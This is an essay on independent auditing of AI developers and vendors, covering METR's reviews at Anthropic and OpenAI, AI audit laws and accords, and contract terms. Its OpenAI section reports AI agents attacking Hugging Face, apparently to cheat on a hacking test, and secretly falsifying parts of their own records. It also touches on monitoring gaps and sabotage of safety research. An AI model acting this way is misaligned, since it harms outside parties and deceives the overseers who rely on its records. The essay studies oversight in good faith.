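METR had also seen examples of past worrying behaviour, and of how the monitoring had responded, that Anthropic left out of the public report. According to 春夏冬, METR concluded from these examples that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two ways in which models could sabotage safety research were riskier. A reader who had assumed the worst about the missing evidence, as the theory of disclosure recommends, would have been right. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since they could show an attacker what the monitoring misses. But without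 a reviewer who had seen both versions, the public would not have known that the omission mattered.

METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items and have people attack its monitoring from end to end to find gaps. It also wanted Anthropic to consider how AI could undermine the company's safety decisions.

Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. But a veto makes published reviews hard to interpret as a group, because readers cannot know whether a company has blocked others. Visitors to Chatbot Arena had the same problem because developers kept some scores private.

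### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

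- METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI had asked for one of them.
- The inquiry did not cover whether similar incidents had happened before, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were effective.
- The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
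- OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, and say whether redactions had removed anything important.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To check whether this was enough of the evidence, METR randomly sampled 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the senders in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the senders of only three of those.

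With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly have been between 4% and 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search. This time METR traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the collection.

METR learned only on its third visit, from the additional transcripts, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. It found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale, and could not rule out better-hidden cases. Assessors of AI agents may therefore have to consider whether the agents have altered the evidence, even if the company is honest.

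METR's freedom to state its limitations was probably important here. After its first visit, METR asked for broader data, but OpenAI said this would take too long and chose to go ahead with what METR already had. METR then wrote in its second draft that it could be missing important events. OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them the larger collection. The published report would have been much less reliable if OpenAI had controlled what METR said about its data.

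Many transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so METR had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR says its agents made mistakes it did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the ones they were reading about. It also isn't confident it would have noticed if its agents had lied. The inquiry would get a very low grade for shared technology on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, however financially independent it was.

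OpenAI commented on four drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

METR admits in a footnote that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this worry affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its main claims. The admission is to METR's credit, but it shows that refusing a fee does not remove every conflict of interest, because an assessor that needs a developer's permission to do its work has a reason to keep the relationship friendly.

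### Who pays

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment for its assessments, which fits the financial part of that rule well because a developer can't reward a favourable report with a higher fee.

METR's free use of OpenAI's models is less concerning than a fee would be, because it covered a cost of the investigation and gave METR no obvious reason to flatter the company. But many nonprofits would struggle to find $400,000 for six days' work, so a developer could limit an inquiry just by offering less free use. OpenAI also had to raise METR's usage limit, from 40 million tokens (fragments of text) per minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

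Anthropic does pay the consultancy Accenture, another of its evaluators. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic wants a pooled fund or government to pay for such work eventually, but neither source of funding exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the team that does the work may depend heavily on it.

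Anthropic is also discussing whether METR and other nonprofits could fund some of the work inside the company themselves. This would avoid a fee, but charities would be paying to check a company that could afford the checks itself. A pooled fund seems better, provided someone other than the developer chooses the assessor, as in the Gujarat experiment.

### Access and the right to publish

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff much the same access as its own employees. Six people received company computers, workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk team. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material. They also need special approval to see the design of Anthropic's models, because METR works with other developers and might accidentally leak details.

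Leaks are a reasonable worry. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three stages, which 春夏冬 sets out:

| Stage | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
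| 1 | Only what a narrow investigation needs, as decided by Anthropic | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | Broader | No approval needed, but Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories, and the evaluator can say whether the removals were justified |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Same as stage 2 |

The lack of a veto is a clear improvement on the terms of METR's October review. However, Anthropic has the final say on whether information belongs to a protected category. If it removes something important, METR can tell readers that information is missing but cannot disclose it.

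For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public information about the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. Each company received a private report and decided which of its confidential evidence METR could publish, but METR says none had editorial control.

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a common criticism of these arrangements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lends it some support. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had extensive access and could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic could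 redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced for stage 3.

METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence was withheld, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it. That judgement was difficult even for people who had seen everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

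Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for the government and banks can't stop admitting them. Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily, although it has signed the White House accord, in which companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

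Assessors who share an office with a developer's staff may also come to see things as the staff do, or hope to join them. A waiting period before moving between assessor and developer would reduce the second problem, but a long wait might discourage some of the people who best understand how frontier developers work. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous assessments. Anthropic separates the six METR staff from their METR colleagues, which protects Anthropic's secrets but does not make the six more independent of the company.

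### Claims that nobody knows how to verify

The immaturity of the science is a more basic problem, which better terms would not solve. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" frontier developers is premature. Cotra was one of the OpenAI investigators but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay points out that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but a good score may mean only that training has taught the model to do well on them.

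The two METR assessments support this view. At OpenAI, the investigators mostly asked what had happened. They could give approximate answers, such as how many agents took part, and estimate how much of the record they had seen. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report, it asked whether the risk of a future catastrophe was low. METR agreed that it was, but did not trust the report's methods to reveal a high risk if there were one, so its answer must have rested partly on its own judgement. Another expert with the same access could reasonably have disagreed.

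Cotra concludes that developers should make evidence about risk public, because a field can't develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Anthropic in effect replies that some evidence would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see it and publish reasoned conclusions instead. Both positions have merit, but security is a better reason for withholding evidence than commercial secrecy. Publishing a gap in the monitoring could help someone exploit it. Withholding evidence because competitors might benefit mainly protects the company, unless the evidence would speed up a dangerous race. Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a commercial concern or a safety concern, and an outsider can't tell which.

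### What the assessments have changed

The clearest changes so far are to the developers' own documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence came from a staff survey, and METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence about risk. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

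METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so it published one review of the original and another of the anticipated revision. METR (2026) had done the same in March with two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewing both versions is a good safeguard. If METR had reviewed only the corrected report, readers would have seen a stronger argument and never known that the original had problems. Readers of NCS4's public report on Evolv's scanners had no earlier version to compare it with.

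Preparing for an outside assessment can also uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during hacking tests, and reported three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. METR had not yet analysed that set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

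It is much harder to show that an assessment has changed a decision about whether to train, use or release a model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had revised its threshold for automated AI research in the Risk Report. METR can disagree publicly, but it cannot make the company act.

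## Laws and voluntary accords: what they require and what compliance studies find

METR sees Anthropic's evidence because Anthropic allows it to. A law could make outside testing compulsory, and New York City has tried this with hiring software since July 2023. The city's experience suggests that an audit requirement achieves little if companies can decide whether it applies to them.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

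Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the share of that group the tool selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it would risk a lawsuit under other laws. The audit also doesn't check whether the tool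 finds good employees, so software that picked applicants at random would do very well.

City rules disqualify an auditor who helped build or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for applicants.

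These low numbers are hard to interpret because employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their tools, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that posted no audit may therefore have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or be breaking the law. If 5% of the 391 employers used covered tools, about 20 should have posted audits, and nearly all of them did. If half used covered tools, more than 90% of those were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer broke the law.

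The same discretion makes the audits that employers published hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have concluded that the score played only a minor part in its decisions and posted nothing.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who work under the law, and their findings support the less charitable reading. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The Center for Democracy and Technology likewise cites the law as an example of a mandate too narrow to change what employers do. The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every large employer to declare whether it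 uses scoring software and to explain any exemption it claims, so that silence would itself be a violation.

Weak enforcement made matters worse, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The city's consumer protection department relied on complaints but received only two in the law's first two years, which is unsurprising because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

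### Rules that make vendors state limitations

HTI-1, a 2024 US health department rule for suppliers of certified electronic record systems, covers more kinds of flaws than a bias audit does. From January 2025, suppliers had to give customers 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied with those systems. The facts include the tool's known limitations, the uses its developer warns against, how well the training data match the intended setting, and who carried out any external validation.

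HTI-1 did not require suppliers to carry out external validation, so a supplier with no results could mark that information as unavailable. Even this would help a hospital tell a supplier that had never tested its tool from one that was hiding a bad result. But the rule gave the information only to users of the software, so a hospital comparing suppliers might not see it until after buying. The rule also did little about tools that hospitals bought separately from other companies.

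In December 2025 the department proposed withdrawing the disclosure requirements as part of HTI-5, a package that would remove more than half of the criteria for certifying health software. It took comments until 27 February 2026. Under the proposal, hospitals would have to ask for the same facts themselves. That would be hardest for small, independent hospitals, which are also less likely to test products on their own patients.

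The EU AI Act requires the instructions for "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and border control, to state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also say how the system performs for particular groups of people. A vendor of X-ray software could not meet this standard by stating only that its product "finds 90% of cases".

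The Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor, and their providers can avoid one by following officially recognised standards in full. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that EU product law already requires, which often involves an outside body.

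These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the two dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. General-purpose models have separate rules, and according to Tech Policy Press, the accompanying code of practice sets out when their developers need independent assessments.

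### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
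- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The last layer, a board committee, is a sensible addition. At JPMorgan, the head of the team that approved the faulty risk model reported to the chief executive, who had an interest in the trading results. A committee would give reviewers someone else to report problems to, provided its members understood the reports.

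The accord creates no legal duties, although the companies accepted that some of its measures might become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a more specific criticism, that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the criticism is correct. Anthropic, for example, could probably satisfy the accord with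 an assessment from either METR, which takes no fee, or Accenture, which does.

In early December the six signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January to review compliance.

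This order is odd because the auditors will be in place up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. The companies will also write those standards themselves. Appointing the auditors early might help if they can influence the standards, but they would then be checking rules they had helped write. The audits have no deadline, so the first board meetings may have nothing from the auditors to discuss.

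### California, Illinois and New York State

California has started with who may call themselves an independent AI auditor, a question the accord left open. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations". *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), published when the legislature passed the bill, reported that the state must begin certifying these organizations by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, and requires the state to set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit".

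Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California defines an AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit need not involve testing the product itself. An earlier version of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

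The first version of SB 813, in 2025, would also have given developers of certified models some protection against injury claims. Developers would have had equally strong incentives to seek certification and to find a lenient certifier. StateScoop and Xinhua mention no such protection in the signed laws, and no rule about who pays the verifiers or who may publish their findings.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and also called for mandatory national safety requirements.

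An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further by requiring major frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year. Unlike New York City's employers, these companies are few and their products are well known, so they would find it hard to argue that the law does not apply to them.

New York State chose a third approach in November 2026 and plans to test models itself. A state tester does not need a developer's repeat business, and a developer cannot replace it with a more lenient one. But the state would need access to models before their release and would have to recruit from a small group of experts whom developers can pay far more.

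### The federal draft

A discussion draft in Congress would require audits and federally license the auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), drafted in June by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of the law's passage and be audited every six months. Refusing could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

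Some of its terms are stronger than any METR has obtained. Verifiers could demand unredacted records and interview staff, and would have to report any important limit on their access. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to tell the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a similar proposal, that findings should expire when their assumptions no longer hold.

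The terms on independence are harder to reconcile. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding, but the developer would choose among licensed verifiers and presumably pay the one it chose. There would be few customers of this size, so a verifier that lost one might lose much of its income. The government could write conflict-of-interest rules and withdraw the licence of a verifier that approved inadequate safeguards, but developers could still prefer a verifier with a reputation for leniency.

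Under the draft, verifiers would also have the extremely difficult task of judging whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. METR has struggled to judge even the risk, and there is no accepted way to weigh it against the benefits.

The public would learn little from the answers. Reports would go to a federal centre, and to state attorneys general who asked for them, but would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The centre would publish only redacted summaries of findings across developers, so customers might not learn which developer had failed.

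The draft would protect verifiers almost completely from lawsuits if a model they had audited caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need "clear and convincing" evidence of wilful misconduct. There is a reasonable case for some protection, since the draft defines a catastrophe as at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and few auditors could insure against that. But a paid tester's honesty depends partly on what it stands to lose, and under the draft it would mainly risk its licence and reputation.

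The draft would also block states from regulating model development, which would probably override at least part of the Illinois law. The audit requirement and the block on state laws would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have a year to hire a verifier, so the audits might run for only about two years.

The table compares the main schemes. For the EU, it shows what happens when a biometric system needs an outside assessor.

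| Scheme | Who appoints the assessor | Who pays | Who may see or publish the results | Liability relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Employer must publish a summary | None |
| EU AI Act | Usually the vendor, from officially approved bodies | Vendor | Vendor must give customers accuracy figures and limitations | None |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Board committee receives the reports | None |
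| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | State decides who qualifies | No rule reported | No rule reported | None reported |
| Federal draft | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Presumably the developer | Federal centre receives reports and publishes combined findings | Near-total immunity for verifiers |

None of these schemes is known to stop the company under test from choosing its own assessor, except in a few cases under the EU Act, where a public authority assesses biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use. The Gujarat experiment suggests that letting companies choose is a serious flaw, although it tested removing that choice only in combination with other changes.

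### A clearinghouse to choose and pay auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a remedy much like the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay for the audits, but auditors could not win more work by pleasing them.

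According to the memo, safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This is slightly exaggerated, since academics often test public products without permission, but it is largely true of claims that can't be checked without access to a company's internal evidence.

Because the fees would be opt-in, the developers with the most to hide could stay out of the scheme, and Jin and colleagues' experiments suggest that many customers would not be suspicious enough of those developers. An assigned auditor could also take its fee and do very little. The Gujarat reform included repeat measurements, and a clearinghouse would need some equivalent, such as having a second firm repeat a random sample of tests.

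The memo also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It therefore proposes that private auditors do the technical work under federal oversight. But the clearinghouse would control which firms got work, so an administration that wanted lenient audits could still influence them. Random assignment among accredited firms would limit that power, though officials would still decide which firms to accredit.

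### Cost, supply and false assurance

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of model use for its inquiry, less than 0.1% of the federal draft's revenue threshold. For a start-up with $2 million in annual revenue, a $100,000 audit would take 5% of that revenue. Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to take part if assurance is too expensive, and suggests matching the requirements to the risk.

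Strict rules on who may audit could also raise the price of audits. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* warns that requiring credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators, and suggests that openness about methods may matter more. Excluding university researchers would be especially harmful, since they produced much of the best evidence on sepsis models and legal tools without any licence. A registration law could avoid this by applying only to audits that companies use to show compliance.

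In its work on AI accountability, NTIA cites a commenter who thought that if AI auditors could be sued for false assurance, as financial auditors can, their audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. That would make an auditor's duty clearer, but buyers would learn very little from a pass certificate about where a product fails. Protecting auditors from lawsuits would let them write more openly about doubtful points, but would also give them less reason to be careful. A compromise would be to protect only auditors who publish their methods and follow them.

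The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed scheme could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Audits under Local Law 144 do not cover the right risks and harms, because they leave out disability and age and do not test whether a tool can identify good workers. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that even well-designed schemes face a technical obstacle, because evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to.

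Even an honest audit can do harm if buyers rely on it too much. Suppose 10% of products have a serious fault, an official audit catches half of the faulty ones, a buyer's own test catches 60%, and no sound product fails either test. If the buyer relies only on the audit, a product that passes has a 5.3% chance of being faulty, compared with 4.3% if the buyer relies only on its own test. A buyer that stopped testing because the product had a certificate would therefore be slightly worse off than before the audit existed. Using both tests would lower the chance to about 2.2%, provided their misses were independent.

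## Contracts and disclosure documents: what they hide and which terms bring limitations out

A buyer that wants to run its own test in addition to an official audit needs a contract that allows it. Vendors usually write the first draft of that contract, and small buyers often sign it unchanged. In most of the documents researchers have studied, vendors promise little about how well a product works.

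### What vendors promise in writing

*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the public terms of 86 generative AI products. Newman and Sawicki chose the products from a venture capital firm's list of the most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. Their research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants coded each set of terms, and Newman and Sawicki settled any differences.

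| Clause | Share of products |
|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 97.7% |
| Lets one side change the terms without the other's agreement | 96.5% |
| Rules out some kinds of damages, such as indirect or punitive damages | 96.5% |
| Bars negligence claims | 84.9% |
| Caps damages | 83.7% |
| Voids earlier promises and statements | 67.4% |

Clauses that void earlier promises matter most for performance claims. If a salesperson writes that a product is 95% accurate but the contract omits the figure, such a clause will usually stop the buyer from suing over that promise, because American courts generally enforce these clauses. The FTC can still act against a false advertisement, but buyers may get no money back, as happened to Evolv's customers.

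Even a buyer with a valid claim might recover very little. Most of the liability caps depend at least partly on what the customer paid, and those that are only a fixed sum range from $50 to $500.

The study left out products such as IBM Watson, whose makers typically rely on private contracts, so a bank or a large hospital may get better terms than those it examined. The study also recorded only what the terms contain, and courts may not enforce all of them.

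Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a guide published by Stanford Law School, compares AI contracts with those for other online software, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Only 17% of the AI contracts committed the vendor to complying with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of the others. Only 17% included a warranty that the product would work as its documentation describes, compared with 42% of the others. The two groups differed less on liability, which vendors capped in 88% of AI contracts and 81% of the others.

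Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts or their dates. If there were only 30, the true share behind each 17% figure could plausibly be from 7% to 34%. A documentation warranty also covers only what the documentation states. If the manual for X-ray software gives no detection rate for children, the software may miss most collapsed lungs in children and still comply with the warranty.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that build on its models, make customers responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit their purposes. The terms disclaim any warranty of accuracy and generally limit each side's liability to the previous 12 months' fees. Customers must also tell their own users that factual statements "may be false, incomplete, misleading". This warning applies equally to every answer, so customers can't learn from it which tasks the model does badly.

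### What developers publish about their tests

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose AI models on 100 disclosure items. Two researchers scored each item independently, and companies could respond before publication. Their responses raised scores by almost ten points on average. The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

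Most developers publish test results, but often without the details an outsider would need to repeat them. Wan and colleagues count a test as reproducible only if the developer releases the code and prompts. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

The index has become less informative about limitations. Earlier editions scored them separately, but the 2025 edition merged them with risks and trustworthiness. A developer may therefore earn points for discussing dangerous misuse without mentioning the ordinary tasks its model does badly.

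The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are hard to compare because 55 of the 100 items were new and only nine were unchanged. Some companies did become less open. Even AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its model's energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Participation also fell, with seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted preparing reports, down from 14 the year before. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public information. One company that declined said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses, yet the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, reports that the four business-focused developers scored about five times as many points as the others on data, computing power and other inputs. Business customers may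 be demanding this information and getting it, though four companies are too few to be sure.

Developers often publish test results in a model card, a short document that also sets out the model's intended uses and limitations. A team led by Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, proposed the format in 2019 and recommended reporting results separately for different groups of people. A children's clinic could learn from a good card that nobody had tested an X-ray model on children. But a developer can leave the limitations section blank or fill it with generalities. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on the website Hugging Face in 2024 and found that the limitations and evaluation sections were among those developers filled in least often. A card for a general-purpose model also can't describe a product that another vendor has built on it using the vendor's own instructions and data.

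### Clauses that forbid publishing benchmarks

Customers could fill some of these gaps by publishing their own tests, unless their contract has an anti-benchmarking clause, which forbids them to run comparative tests or publish the results without the vendor's consent. Lawyers also call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s, he helped publish a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then banned customers from publishing benchmarks without its permission, and other database companies copied the ban.

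Some AI vendors have similar terms. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026) records that Luma AI, which sells video-generation software, forbids customers to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Anthropic's use restrictions are narrower and forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service". This would not stop a hospital from publishing a test, but it might worry a rival vendor that wanted to run a comparison.

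Nobody seems to have counted how many AI vendors ban benchmarks. Newman and Sawicki did not look for such clauses. ConductAtlas lists Luma's clause as common to 281 of 352 platforms, but its examples from other companies include a Tinder rule against displaying phone numbers. The figure therefore appears to cover use restrictions of all kinds.

Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud have used a milder clause that lets customers publish a benchmark if they disclose everything needed to repeat it. In return, customers must let the cloud company test their products. The disclosure requirement protects vendors from careless or rigged tests. But a hospital can't publish patients' X-rays, so its contract would need to let an independent laboratory repeat the test in confidence.

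Courts may well refuse to enforce a complete ban on publishing test results. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a clause that barred customers from publishing reviews and benchmark results without the company's consent. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that prevent individuals from publishing assessments of a product's performance, but it may not help a company that negotiated its contract.

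Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that AI developers probably hold no copyright in their models' outputs or weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), which weakens any attempt to restrict how the outputs or weights are used. They knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its terms, although some had suspended accounts. Their article covers AI terms of use in general, not benchmark bans in particular.

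Even an unenforceable ban can deter customers from publishing. A hospital that relies on a product every day won't want to risk losing access, and its lawyers may advise against publication just to avoid a dispute. Henderson and Lemley say one reason not to enforce many of these terms is that they discourage good-faith research.

### A trial on data the vendor has never seen

A buyer can learn the most before signing, while it can still decline the deal. The buyer can run the product on its own past cases, whose outcomes it knows, and compare the results with the vendor's claim.

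During a trial, a vendor could supply a better version than it later delivers, or have staff quietly correct the output. The buyer should record the version and settings in the contract and hold back some test cases to run after delivery. If the product runs on the vendor's computers, as legal research tools usually do, the buyer should use each case only once.

A vendor may also offer a short pilot instead of a trial, but a pilot reveals little about what the product misses, as with Evolv's scanners.

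### A signed list of known limitations

A trial covers only the cases a buyer thinks to include. The vendor may know of other problems from its own tests or other customers. The buyer can ask for a signed schedule that lists each known limitation with the measured result, sample size, product version and date. The schedule can also list each common use that the vendor has not tested.

"Untested" could be the most useful entry. Jin and colleagues found that people are not suspicious enough when a seller says nothing. A buyer might overlook a missing figure for children but would notice the entry "children: untested".

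A vendor can evade the schedule by warning that any output may be wrong in any circumstances, which covers every limitation without identifying one, much as Grossman expected of sellers who feared lawsuits. Requiring a measured result or the word "untested" for each entry makes this harder. A vendor can also leave out an embarrassing test. The buyer can ask the vendor to sign a statement that the list is complete to its knowledge, and to agree that the cap on damages won't apply to a known limitation it omitted.

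The schedule also needs to be part of the contract. If it stays in an email or a sales presentation, a clause that voids earlier promises may cancel it. Pieces had to promise Texas that it would disclose limitations to its customers, but other buyers can ask for the same disclosure without waiting for an investigation.

### A warranty with a number in it

A limitation schedule describes a product's past performance. To cover future performance, a buyer can ask for a warranty that the product will reach a stated score on an agreed test, with a stated remedy if it doesn't.

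Grossman's argument that warranties can replace disclosure assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of failure. A test on stored cases at a fixed threshold nearly meets that condition, because the result doesn't depend on how staff respond to alarms. The vendor guarantees how the software performs on those cases and takes no responsibility for what the hospital does with the result.

Loose wording would make the warranty easy to satisfy. A vendor could meet a detection target by lowering the alarm threshold, so the warranty also needs a limit on false alarms. The vendor could also reject difficult images as "unusable", so the contract should count any image that a doctor could read. The remedy must be large enough to make the vendor fix faults. If a fix costs $100,000 and the penalty is a $5,000 credit, the vendor will pay the credit.

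### Changes and errors after the sale

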